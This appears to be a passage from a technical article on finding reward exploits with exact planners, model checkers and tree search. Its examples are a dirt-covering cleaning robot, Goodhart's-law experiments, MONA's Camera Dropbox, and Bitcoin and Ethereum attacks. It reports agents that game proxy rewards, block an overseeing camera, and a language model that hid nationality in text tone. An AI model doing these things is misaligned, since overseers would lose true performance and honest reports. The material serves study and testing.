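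The robot has 25 possible positions and is either carrying dirt or not. Each of the four dirty cells can be dirty, covered or empty, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. That makes at most 25 × 2 × 81 = 4,050 states. The robot can be carrying dirt only if it has emptied a cell, which rules out 400 states and leaves 3,650. With 6 actions and 40 steps, a planner that works backwards from the last step needs 3,650 × 6 × 40 = 876,000 updates, which a computer can do in seconds. A planner that tried every sequence of 40 actions would have to check about 10³¹ of them.

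We can work out part of the answer without running the planner. The sensor reads 20 cells as clean at the start and at most 24 at the end, and the robot earns a point whenever the count rises. Covering all four pieces takes at most 36 steps on any layout, so a robot that delivers nothing can always collect all 4 points. Without discounting, an honest robot with enough time would earn the same. But Osei used γ = 0.95, which favours early points. A robot that covers dirt can go straight to the next piece, while an honest one must visit the bin before picking up another. Every proxy-optimal policy therefore covers at least three pieces and delivers at most one, leaving aside a shaping bonus that Osei added to help the agent learn.

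Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered any dirt it stood on, and the other always carried dirt to the bin. Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action, on one fixed layout. A second network also received a penalty of 2 for each piece it covered and for holding an undelivered piece at the end.

| Policy | Final sensor count | Pieces delivered |
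|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, covers dirt | 24.0 | 0 |
| Hand-written, delivers dirt | 23.9 | 3.6 |
| Network trained on the proxy | 23 | 0 |
| Network trained with the penalty | 23 | 2 |

The sensor barely distinguishes the two hand-written policies. The network trained on the proxy covered two pieces, so it found the exploit but fell short of the optimum. The penalized network covered nothing, but half of each batch it trained on was recorded honest behaviour, because random exploration rarely finds the full sequence of steps needed for a delivery.

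Osei attributes the two missing deliveries to inefficient movement. Solving that layout exactly would show how many deliveries are possible in 40 steps, which may be fewer than four. If the bin is in one corner and the dirt fills the four cells at the opposite corner, delivering everything takes at least 56 steps.

### A proof that lists outcomes

Osei also proved that, in every episode,

proxy = true + cost

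Here the proxy is the total rise in the sensor count, the true reward is the number of pieces delivered, and the cost is the number of penalized events. The proof covers everything that can happen to a piece of dirt. The table adds the case where the robot leaves a piece alone, which contributes nothing.

| By the end, the piece is | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| still on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
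| covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| in the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| still in the robot | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The equation holds in each row, so it also holds for the sum over all four pieces. This short table therefore covers all 10³¹ action sequences. It also guarantees that if the environment keeps the robot's cost at or below K, the true reward is at least the proxy minus K. The proof depends on the one-piece limit, because a robot holding two pieces at the end would add 2 to the proxy but only 1 to the cost.

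The reported results do not all fit the equation. For the network trained on the proxy, Osei gives a proxy total of 2, a true total of 0 and a cost of 2. Starting from 20 clean cells, a rise of 2 gives a sensor count of 22, but the reported count is 23. For the penalized network, the proxy total of 3, true total of 2 and cost of 1 match its count of 23. That network covered nothing, so its cost must come from a piece that it picked up and never delivered, although the paper says the final policy does not do this.

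The penalty for undelivered dirt also applies only at step 40, but the network's input does not include the step number. Two situations with the same input can therefore lead to different rewards. An exact planner has to track the step, as the backward calculation does.

### How large a table can get

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) built complete tables for 155 environments used to train agents: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels from the Procgen game collection and 33 on gridworlds. Nobody had known how many states many of them had. The tables range from tens of states to tens of millions, and the most demanding took about five days to build and analyse. The researchers used up to 128 processor threads and 500 GB of memory.

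They kept the tables manageable by using only deterministic environments and limiting episodes to between 10 and 200 steps. Their tables for Atlantis, an Atari game with four actions, show how much merging repeated states saves.

| Steps | States in the table | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 1 million |
| 20 | 471 | 10¹² |
| 30 | 4,560 | 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 56,300 | 10³⁰ |
| 70 | 141,000 | 10⁴² |

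The number of states grows much faster in other games. Asteroids has 5.1 million states after ten steps. In Pong, 30 steps cover only 15 seconds of play, so a 30-step table would miss an exploit that takes a minute to set up.

### Searching forward from one state

When a table would be too large to store, a tester can search forward from a single state. The simplest search tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth H and takes the first action of the best sequence. With k actions and no chance moves, there are kᴴ sequences, or 65,536 at depth 8 in the 5×5 grid.

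A search that is too shallow can report a false exploit or miss a real one. With the pit reward at +5, a search of depth 4 to 7 from the start reaches the pit but not the goal, so it selects the pit even though the goal is worth more. With the pit reward at +20, a search of depth 3 misses a real exploit.

Rewards beyond depth H can change the return by at most γᴴ × R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward for one step. In the unedited grid, keeping this error below 1 point requires searching to depth 104, which means 4¹⁰⁴, or about 4 × 10⁶², action sequences. Merging nodes that represent the same state at the same depth reduces the tree to about 2,000 nodes, because no level can have more than 20 nodes. Merging only helps if the search keeps returning to the same states.

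Chance makes the tree wider, since each action can lead to many states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a search can look at a random sample of outcomes instead. Their algorithm calls the simulator C times for each action and estimates the value of each sampled state in the same way, one level deeper:

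V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × (1/C) × Σ V_{h−1}(s′) ]

The sum runs over the C sampled states, and V₀ is 0. This is the Bellman update with a sample average in place of the exact expectation. The running time grows as (kC)ᴴ and does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. Kearns and colleagues proved that with suitable values of C and H, the resulting policy's return is within ε of the best possible from every state.

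The guarantee requires a huge amount of computation. For the 5×5 grid and an ε of 1 point, their formulas give a depth of 248 and about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ samples per action. (kC)ᴴ then has more than 3,900 digits, while value iteration solves the same grid with 720 updates. A tester would have to use a much smaller depth and far fewer samples, and would lose the guarantee.

Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at greater depths, where estimates influence the result less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root. But they also proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth with depth if it can only call the simulator. Their example is a tree in which each state offers two actions and only one randomly chosen leaf at depth H gives a reward. Finding that leaf takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls.

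That tree also describes a well-hidden exploit. If a reward bug appears only after one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, a search may have to try around a million sequences to find it. Reading the reward code might reveal the bug in minutes, so it makes sense to read the code as well as search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search reduces the work by spending most of its simulations on actions that have done well so far. Each simulation follows the existing tree down to an untried action, adds a node there, plays on (often at random) to estimate a return, and updates the averages along the path. The usual rule for choosing an action inside the tree is to take the highest value of

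average return + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c sets how much it explores. The second term grows for neglected actions, so the search eventually returns to them.

Monte Carlo tree search can take too long in practice. *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning* (2022) contrasts it with sparse sampling, which is slow but comes with a guarantee, and notes that the number of simulations tree search needs in the worst case is a tower of exponentials. Smaller rewards on other branches can lead the search away from a high reward. Some versions also limit how many branches a node may have. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) gives the limit as kNᵅ for N visits, with k and α chosen by the user. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, a node visited 10,000 times has at most 100 branches.

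*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis with browser demonstrations of theoretical agents, shows how planning depth and the number of simulations affect what an agent finds. One gridworld contains a dispenser that gives reward and a special tile that changes the agent so that everything it perceives has the maximum reward. The agent, which plans six steps ahead, searches for the dispenser until the special tile is within six steps, then goes straight to the tile and afterwards does nothing useful. A test that ended before the agent came near the tile would have missed this behavior. In another experiment, an agent with very few simulations per decision never found the dispenser.

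A tester can confirm an exploit that a tree search finds by replaying it in the simulator and checking its return. If the search finds no exploit, the tester learns little unless the search covered every branch to a sufficient depth. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes Forward Search Sparse Sampling, an algorithm that keeps upper and lower bounds on each value and skips a branch only when the bounds show that it cannot affect the result.

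### The Brute and sticky actions

A simple search has exploited a benchmark built on Atari games. The original Arcade Learning Environment, a platform for testing agents on these games, always started each game in the same state, and a given sequence of actions always had the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a good sequence instead of learning to react to the game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) describe the Brute, a search algorithm that some of them had developed to exploit this.

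The Brute treats the entire history of an episode as its state, so it never merges situations reached by different histories. It stores a tree of all the histories it has tried. After each episode, it works back from the end and updates the best known return at every step. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity, so in a deterministic game every other stored value is a return that the Brute can achieve, though better ones may exist. It then replays the best sequence found so far, with occasional random actions to look for improvements. Machado and colleagues liken it to a method for choosing a good strategy from a restricted class, described by Kearns, Mansour and Ng in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*.

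In an earlier evaluation, the Brute outperformed the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. To remove its advantage, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, which make the environment repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 at each time step instead of carrying out the new one. They compared average scores with and without sticky actions after 50 million frames of training.

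| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Machado and colleagues also considered starting each game from a random position, but the game stays deterministic after that, so algorithms like the Brute still perform well. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turned sticky actions on by default.

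A tester should give the planner the same randomness that the agent will face. An exact planner on a deterministic table can time every action perfectly, so it will report tricks that depend on perfect timing. Machado and colleagues mention the game Q*bert, where an agent can trigger bugs with a precisely timed sequence of actions. With sticky actions, a trick that needs ten changes of action, each on an exact time step, works only 0.75¹⁰ = 5.6% of the time. Sticky actions also require the table to record the previous action, because the next outcome depends on it. In the 5×5 grid, this raises the number of states from 20 to about 80, which is still easy to solve.

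### Probabilistic model checkers

A tester can use an existing probabilistic model checker instead of writing a planner. Engineers use these tools to verify systems that involve chance. The tools build the state table from a description of the environment, and the tester can use them to answer questions about all possible policies. PRISM is an established model checker, and its modelling language has become the usual one. Storm, the subject of the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, also accepts models in that language.

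A typical query returns the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a labelled set of states. In First Orchard, the best possible player wins with probability 0.6314. In the cleaning gridworld, a tester could label the states in which the robot has covered all four pieces of dirt. The probability would be 1, since nothing stops the robot from covering everything. If it were 0, no agent could produce that outcome under any reward function. This is a stronger result than finding an honest optimum, but the tester must name the bad outcome in advance.

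Storm can also combine goals. One query in the tutorial finds the longest expected game among policies that win at least 60% of the time. A tester can use the same kind of query to find the lowest true return among policies that reach a given proxy return, which is the calculation from the previous section.

It also returns an optimal policy, but a list of actions for thousands of states is hard to read. Volk and colleagues first got a decision tree with 15 layers for the orchard game. After they added conditions such as "more apples than any other fruit", the software found a small tree within a minute, which amounts to picking the fruit with the most pieces left. Simplifying a policy this way would also help a person judge a possible exploit. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) lists another useful feature, generating counterexamples that show how a model violates a requirement.

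The accuracy of the answers depends on the solver's settings. When Volk and colleagues raised Storm's precision setting from its default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, the reported chance of winning fell from 0.6314 to 0.5815. A tester therefore needs a small tolerance here, as with value iteration.

The guarantee also applies only to the model as written. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best player's chance of winning then varied from 0.4315 to 0.7961, depending on the die's exact probabilities. A tester who has estimated an environment's probabilities from data can use ranges like these to check whether an exploit still works throughout the range.

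The standard queries assume that the policy can see the whole state. In a version of the game where someone secretly steals fruit before the start, a player who sees the trees wins with probability 0.6657, and one who doesn't wins with probability 0.6599. If no policy with full information can reach a bad state, an agent that sees less can't reach it either. But even if the honest policy is optimal with full information, an agent that can't see the dirt may be unable to follow it, and a cheat may then be its best available policy.

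## What exact solving has revealed in published studies

Researchers have used exact planners to study reward faults in thousands of randomly generated environments, in a gridworld with a camera that the agent can block, and in the payment rules of Bitcoin and Ethereum. The blockchain studies come closest to a practical test, because the rules govern running systems and a flaw in them is worth money.

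### How often the true return rises and then falls

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For an agent trained on a proxy reward, the law predicts that true return first rises as the agent gets better at earning the proxy, then falls. Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by solving small environments under increasing optimization pressure.

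An ordinary planner returns only the best policy, so they needed a way to produce weaker ones. They used two methods, both based on value iteration. The first computes the optimal value Q(s, a) of every action in every state, then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the policy is. In the 5×5 grid with a pit reward of +5, an agent beside the upper pit can carry on to the goal, which is worth 7.77, or step in for 5. At τ = 10 it favours carrying on by odds of only 1.3 to 1, and at τ = 1 by 16 to 1. The second method adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, multiplied by τ, and solves for the best policy under the sum. Both start from nearly random behaviour and approach a proxy-optimal policy as τ falls to zero.

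The environments were gridworlds of up to 14×14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transition probabilities. In each one, the researchers drew two reward functions at random. They used the first as the true reward and made ten proxies by blending it with the second in ten different proportions. They scaled the returns so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The drop is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure.

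"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports that optimizing harder for a proxy reward eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Small drops were much more common than large ones. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often a designer's reward would fail. The rewards were random numbers, whereas designers make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting to penalize a side effect.

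The final policy can also be good despite a drop in true return. An agent whose true return rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.88 counts as a case, although most designers would be pleased with it.

### Distance between the two rewards

Karwowski and colleagues treated each reward as a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and measured how far apart two rewards are by the angle between them. They first removed the part of each reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, which is the part a potential-based bonus could add. The angle is 0 degrees when the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180 degrees in the boat race, where the two rankings are exact opposites.

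Larger angles went with larger drops, but the link was weak. In a separate experiment that varied one factor at a time, the correlation was 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop. The peak in true return also tended to come earlier when the angle was larger (a correlation of −0.34). Drops were slightly larger for far-sighted agents (a correlation of 0.07), and the number of states had no measurable effect.

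A small angle is therefore reassuring to a tester but cannot replace solving the environment, because two proxies at the same angle from the true reward can behave quite differently, depending on the shape of the set of achievable visit counts.

### Why the true return turns down

The visit counts of all policies form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners. Karwowski and colleagues model training as a path through this polytope that moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. They expect most training algorithms to roughly follow this path.

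The example of a robot that cleans two rooms shows what happens on the walk. The coded reward is 3 points for a clean kitchen and 1 for a clean bedroom. The owner also values a clean kitchen at 3 points, but loses 1 point if the robot cleans the bedroom, because a baby sleeps there. We can describe each policy by the chance that the robot cleans each room, instead of by visit counts, so every policy is a point in a square.

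The robot starts with an independent 50% chance of cleaning each room. The proxy reward rises fastest when the probability of cleaning the kitchen grows three times as fast as the probability of cleaning the bedroom, so the robot's policy changes in that ratio until it always cleans the kitchen. After that, the robot can increase the proxy reward only by cleaning the bedroom more often.

| Stage | Chance of cleaning the kitchen | Chance of cleaning the bedroom | Proxy return | True return |
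|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Kitchen at its limit | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| Proxy optimum | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The extra bedroom cleaning does harm from the start, but gains in the kitchen outweigh it at first. Once the kitchen reaches its limit, any further improvement comes only from the harmful bedroom cleaning.

In general, if the path starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the first part of the path raises the true return. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn and follow it. The true return can then fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that boundary. The example meets this condition, since the first angle is 37 degrees and the second is 18.

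The path may meet many boundaries, and the true return could start to fall at any of them. The risk increases along the path because each further unit of change in behaviour brings a smaller gain in proxy return. In the boat race, by contrast, the angle is above 90 degrees, so the true return falls from the first increase in pressure.

### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer first chooses an angle θ that the true reward is believed to lie within. Training stops at the first step where

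gain in proxy return / distance moved in visit counts < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

Length here means the square root of the sum of squares, after removing, as before, the part that cannot affect rankings. Karwowski and colleagues proved that when this inequality holds, the old policy scores higher than the new one under some reward within θ of the proxy. Otherwise, the new policy scores at least as high as the old one under every such reward.

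In the two-room example, the proxy has length √10 = 3.16. With θ at 37 degrees, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90. The first stretch gains 3.16 points per unit of distance, which is more than 1.90, so training continues. The second gains 1, which is less, so training stops when the kitchen reaches its limit, at a true return of 2.33. This is the highest true return on the path, although a robot that cleaned only the kitchen would get 3.

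The rule has to be pessimistic. Suppose another owner values a clean bedroom at 2 points. That reward is only 15 degrees from the proxy, so the rule has to allow for it too, and it stops the robot's training at the same point. This owner gets 4.33 points, but would have got 5 with further training.

In the experiments, the rule prevented a drop in every case, but it often gave up a lot of true return. The table shows the loss of true return compared with training to the proxy optimum, for the first of the two methods.

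| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42% |
| Gridworld, rewards along a path | 41% | 37% |
| Gridworld, rewards at end states | 31% | 22% |
| Tree | 21% | 9% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

In most of these cases, true return never dropped. Even where it did, the paper's fitted line shows that stopping early lost more true return on average than the drop would have, unless the drop exceeded about a fifth of the full range of true return. The rule therefore suits situations where a fall in true return would be much worse than a missed gain.

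The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true reward lies farther from the proxy than the designer believed, the agent may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with expert judgements of the true reward. They also sketch a procedure in which the designer supplies a more accurate reward at each stopping point and training then continues. They prove that it ends at a policy that is optimal under the true reward if the successive rewards converge to that reward. Unlike patching and replanning, this procedure corrects the reward before the agent starts to favour an exploit.

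Each case in the study follows one path of policies. If the true return drops along that path, the two rewards rank two of its policies in opposite order, so the pair of rewards is hackable, which is the widest reading of "every exploit". The 80.7% of cases without a drop could still have hackable rewards, since almost any two different rewards rank some pair of policies off the path in opposite order. The results also do not settle the narrowest reading, because both methods divide probability among tied actions. The policy at full pressure is therefore a mixture of the tied optimal policies, and the worst of them may have a lower true return than the mixture.

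### Camera Dropbox and the planning horizon

Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in *MONA* where an agent can block a camera with a box, was built to contain a known exploit. The researchers computed the agents' policies by value iteration on a complete table, and also ran experiments with a small neural network. According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduced the experiment, the board has 4×4 cells and episodes last at most 50 steps. With one agent and two boxes, there are at most 16 × 17 × 17 = 4,624 arrangements, counting "in the hole" as a seventeenth position for each box.

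The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. Without discounting, blocking the camera to get the second box in increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, and episodes are limited to 50. Any planner that looks far enough ahead will therefore block the camera if it has time to finish.

A planner with a short horizon sees only the cost of blocking the camera, since the reward for the second box lies beyond the steps it considers. But a short horizon also hides the reward for the first box, and an agent that sees no reward has no reason to push anything. The method in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, supplies the missing foresight through an extra reward. For each action, the agent receives

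r = (reward from the environment) + (approval)

and it maximizes only the next step's r. In Camera Dropbox, the approval is the value of the next state to a policy that behaves as the designer wants. Each push towards the hole therefore earns approval, while a move that sets up the camera trick earns it only so far as it helps the intended policy.

The researchers then varied the horizon and added noise to the approval. With accurate approval, only agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons failed at the task, but agents within some range of intermediate horizons still did it honestly. In the 2026 reproduction, agents tampered with the camera at a rate of 91.5% under standard reinforcement learning and 0.0% under *MONA*'s method with accurate approval.

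The result depends on where the approval comes from. The paper proves that if the approval is the value of the next state under an optimal policy for the written reward, then a one-step agent is also optimal for the written reward. The proof is short because value iteration derives its policy the same way, by choosing the action with the highest sum of reward and optimal next-state value. In Camera Dropbox, such an approval would teach the agent to block the camera. Another theorem shows that a one-step agent does at least as well as the policy that supplies the approval, but this is measured by the written reward, including its faults.

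The paper's experiments with language models showed a less obvious version of this problem. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. When the researchers based the approval signal on the decisions a frozen copy of the model later made, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes a spectrum of approval signals. At the end where approval closely follows achieved outcomes, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

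The method also does not prevent exploits that take a single step, and its agents are unlikely to learn good strategies that the source of approval does not recognize as good.

An exploit that appears at one planning horizon doesn't always persist at longer ones, so a tester can't check one long horizon and infer the rest. The paper gives a three-step environment where an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that plans two steps ahead earns −91. Similarly, the +5 pit in the 5×5 grid attracts only planners that look far enough ahead to see the pit but not the goal.

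Checking every horizon takes little extra work. If value iteration starts with every estimate at 0, its first sweep gives the best one-step plan, its second the best two-step plan, and so on. Fifty sweeps therefore cover every horizon in a 50-step episode, provided the planner saves the best actions after each sweep.

For each horizon, the study addresses only the narrowest reading of "every exploit". The researchers designed it around an exploit they already knew, so it does not test whether exact planning would uncover an unsuspected fault. It shows when the known exploit becomes optimal and how a training method can remove the incentive for it.

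### Selfish mining in Bitcoin

The Bitcoin studies do test this. Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle, and a block's creator receives new bitcoins if the block ends up in the accepted chain. Miners are supposed to publish each new block at once and, when two versions of the chain exist, to work on the longer one. If all miners follow these rules, a miner with 20% of the computing power gets 20% of the rewards.

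The payment rule is a written reward function, and its designers wanted it to make honest mining the best policy. Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer had found a policy that can beat honest mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them when the public chain has nearly caught up. Suppose the attacker secretly finds two blocks and the other miners then find one. If everyone had published immediately, the attacker would own two of the three blocks. If the attacker instead releases both secret blocks together, they form the longer chain, so the others' block becomes worthless and the attacker owns both remaining blocks.

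A miner who keeps blocks secret risks wasting them if other miners get ahead. Eyal and Sirer's policy, known as SM1, is profitable only for miners with enough computing power or good enough connections to the network. But SM1 was one hand-written policy, and a smaller miner might profit from a better one.

Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, searched all the attacker's policies. They assumed that every other miner is honest. The state records the number of blocks in the attacker's secret branch, the number the honest miners have added since the branches split, and whether the attacker can contest a tie. After each new block, the attacker chooses one of four actions.

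| Action | When it is possible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | always | The attacker abandons the secret branch, and the honest miners get their h blocks |
| Override | a is greater than h | The attacker publishes h + 1 blocks and gets paid for them |
| Match | the honest miners have just found a block, and the attacker holds one of the same height | The attacker publishes a rival branch of equal length, and the network splits between the two |
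| Wait | always | The attacker keeps mining in secret |

The attacker finds the next block with probability α, its share of the computing power. After a match, the result also depends on the attacker's connectivity, which is the fraction of honest miners that receive the attacker's version first.

### Turning a share into a sum

Ordinary value iteration can't maximize the attacker's share of the blocks, because a share is one total divided by another and does not add up step by step. Sapirshtein and colleagues guess the answer and test the guess. For a guessed share ρ, they give the attacker

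1 − ρ for each of its own accepted blocks, and −ρ for each accepted honest block

and solve for the policy with the highest average reward per step. If the best average is positive, some policy earns a share above ρ. If it is negative, no policy reaches ρ. If it is zero, ρ is the best possible share.

The average reward is positive when the miner's share of blocks is above ρ and zero when the share equals ρ. For example, an honest miner with a third of the computing power gains on average 1/3 of a block per step, and the others gain 2/3. At ρ = 0.3 its average reward is 0.7 × 1/3 − 0.3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.033, and at ρ = 1/3 it is exactly 0.

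The best average falls as ρ rises, so the search can halve the range of possible answers with each solve. It reaches the precision used in the study after 20 solves.

The branches can grow without limit, so the state table is infinite. The researchers capped each branch at 75 blocks, which leaves at most 76 × 76 × 3 = 17,328 states. To see how much the cap matters, they solved two versions of the problem. In one, an attacker who reaches the cap has to give up the secret branch, which can only lower the result. In the other, the attacker receives more at the cap than it could have earned by playing on. The best share in the full problem lies between the two results.

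This method is useful when a table is too large to compute in full. Solving a version that underestimates the reward gives an exploit that really works, and solving a version that overestimates it shows how much better an undiscovered exploit could be.

### What the optimal attack looks like

An attacker with a third of the computing power and no connectivity earns 33.3% of the blocks by mining honestly or by following SM1, and 33.7% by following the optimal policy. Selfish mining therefore becomes profitable at a lower share of the computing power than SM1 had suggested. The gains over SM1 are small elsewhere too. At 47.5% of the computing power, SM1 earns 78.3% and the computed policy earns 80.2%. The upper bound there is about 10 points higher, at 90.5%, because a powerful attacker builds long branches and the cutoff matters more.

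The optimal policies differ from SM1 mainly in when the attacker gives up its secret branch. Under SM1, the attacker abandons the branch as soon as the honest chain is longer. In one computed policy, an attacker with 35% of the mining power and no connectivity keeps mining in secret when it has one block against two public ones, and gives up only when the public chain has three. The solution shows that a strong enough miner does better by sometimes ignoring the longest chain even when everyone else follows it, contrary to what some researchers had argued.

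Sapirshtein and colleagues also used the overpaying version to prove that honest mining is best for small enough miners. They set ρ to the miner's share of the computing power, removed the honest choice at the first block, and solved again, once for the case where the attacker finds that block and once for the case where the others do. If the best average reward is clearly negative both times, every dishonest policy earns less than the miner's share. This fully answers the narrowest reading, because it rules out exploits that tie with honest mining as well as those that beat it. It also needs no separate true reward, since the only acceptable policy is known in advance.

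### A repair that lowered the threshold

Under Bitcoin's rules, a miner who sees two chains of equal length stays with the one that arrived first, which favours a well-connected attacker. As a countermeasure, Eyal and Sirer had proposed that miners choose between such chains at random. This limits an attacker with excellent connections, and they expected it to protect the network from anyone with less than 25% of the computing power.

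Solving the modified protocol, however, showed that the profit threshold for an attacker with a connectivity of 0.5 fell from 25% to 23.21%. Under the original rule, an attacker can contest a tie only with a block prepared in advance, but the new rule lets it catch up from behind, publish late, and still get half the miners to build on its block. The repair closed off the known exploit for some attackers and made a different one more profitable for others. A tester who checked the repair only against SM1 would have approved it, so the attacker's optimal strategy has to be computed again after each patch.

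The threshold also depends on the model's assumption that blocks reach everyone instantly. In a real network they take time, and honest miners sometimes create competing branches by accident. Sapirshtein and colleagues sketch a proof that the threshold then vanishes, so that every miner, however small, has some profitable deviation. Suppose a miner happens to be on a branch that trails k − 1 blocks to k. Honest mining means giving up the whole branch. If the chance of overtaking is q, then trying to do so pays when

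(k + 1) × q > ρ

where ρ is the miner's share of the blocks. A miner with a share of 10% and a 1% chance of overtaking should try once k reaches 10. Such forks are very rare, so the gain may be tiny, and the researchers left its size as an open question. Still, a guarantee that holds for every small miner in one model holds for none of them in the other.

### Choosing the random seed in Ethereum

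Ethereum chooses who proposes each block by lottery, and a participant's chance of being chosen is proportional to the money they have deposited. A random seed determines who may propose a block in each of the 32 time slots in an epoch. To create the seed, each participant commits to a secret number in advance and reveals it when proposing a block, and the protocol combines the revealed numbers.

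The last proposer already knows the other numbers and can change the seed by withholding its block. Suppose proposing the block would give the attacker 2 slots in a later epoch, and withholding it would give the attacker 5. Withholding then loses one block reward now and gains three later. An attacker that controls the last k slots can choose among 2ᵏ seeds, because it can propose or withhold in each slot.

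Some seeds also give the attacker the last slots of the later epoch, which let it choose among seeds again. This planning problem is an MDP, but the usual formulation is too large to write down. Its state must list the outcome of every available seed, and with 32 slots there can be 2³² seeds, so the table would have on the order of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ states.

Reynouard (2026), in *Pseudo-MDPs*, avoids this by recording the state before the seeds appear. At that point, the only thing that matters is how many of the last slots the attacker controls, which is a number from 0 to 32. The table therefore has 33 states. The Bellman update becomes an average over possible sets of seeds, taking the best seed in each:

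W(σ) = average of [ max over seeds of (slots won − blocks withheld + γ W(σ′)) ]

Here σ is the number of last slots controlled now and σ′ the number under the chosen seed.

Computing that average directly would still mean looking at billions of seeds, but the seeds follow a regular pattern. Let F(v) be the probability that the best of the current options is worth at most v. If the attacker controls one more slot, it has all the old options, plus an equal number of new ones that each cost one extra block. Since the seeds are independent, the probability for the larger set is

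F(v) × F(v + 1)

Applying this rule 32 times covers all 2³² seeds. One sweep then takes 1.19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and about ten sweeps are enough. Reynouard measures the value of each state relative to the others, so the method works even when later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

In the solution, compared with controlling none of the last slots, controlling the last one is worth 1.16 block rewards, the last two 2.12, and the last three 2.95. Suppose one seed gives the attacker two slots, including the last, and another gives four slots, none at the end, but requires withholding a block. The second seed has the higher immediate reward, 3 compared with 2 after subtracting the withheld block. Adding the value of the last slot raises the first seed's total to 3.16, so the attacker should choose it despite the lower immediate reward.

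The optimal attack on Ethereum's RANDAO does only marginally better than a short-sighted one that takes the best immediate reward, and neither earns much more than honest behaviour. This agrees with *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024), an earlier exact treatment that models the attack as an MDP with the observed seeds in its state. Reynouard concludes that a rational attacker would probably choose the short-sighted attack, which is easier to program correctly.

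The study answers the narrowest reading of the question by showing that the worst an attacker can do under these rules is modest. It also bears on the broader reading, because a nearly optimal exploit needs no planning. But it treats every block as equally valuable. In practice some blocks are worth far more than others, and an attacker who could wait for those would gain more. Reynouard's calculation also considers only one attacker at a time.

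### When no exact solution is available

The single-agent planners used in these studies cannot handle several attackers at once. Each attacker's best policy depends on what the others do, so there is no fixed transition table to solve. *SquirRL* (2019), a framework for finding weaknesses in blockchain payment rules, instead trains attackers with deep reinforcement learning. It can handle competing attackers and continuous states, where policy iteration is impractical.

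The first test compared the trained attackers with attacks whose theoretical results were already known, which they approximated. Small exact solutions are a sensible way to check a method before applying it where no exact answer exists. Passing the check doesn't guarantee success there, though, because a learner that comes close to the optimum against honest opponents may still miss a better attack when several opponents adapt to one another.

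*SquirRL* therefore does not fully answer any of the three readings. As with tree search, a tester can confirm an attack that the method finds but learns little when it finds none. *SquirRL* acknowledges that the method "cannot prove the security of a mechanism" and recommends it as a quick way for protocol designers to build intuition where theoretical analysis is infeasible.

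## What the optimum says about a trained policy

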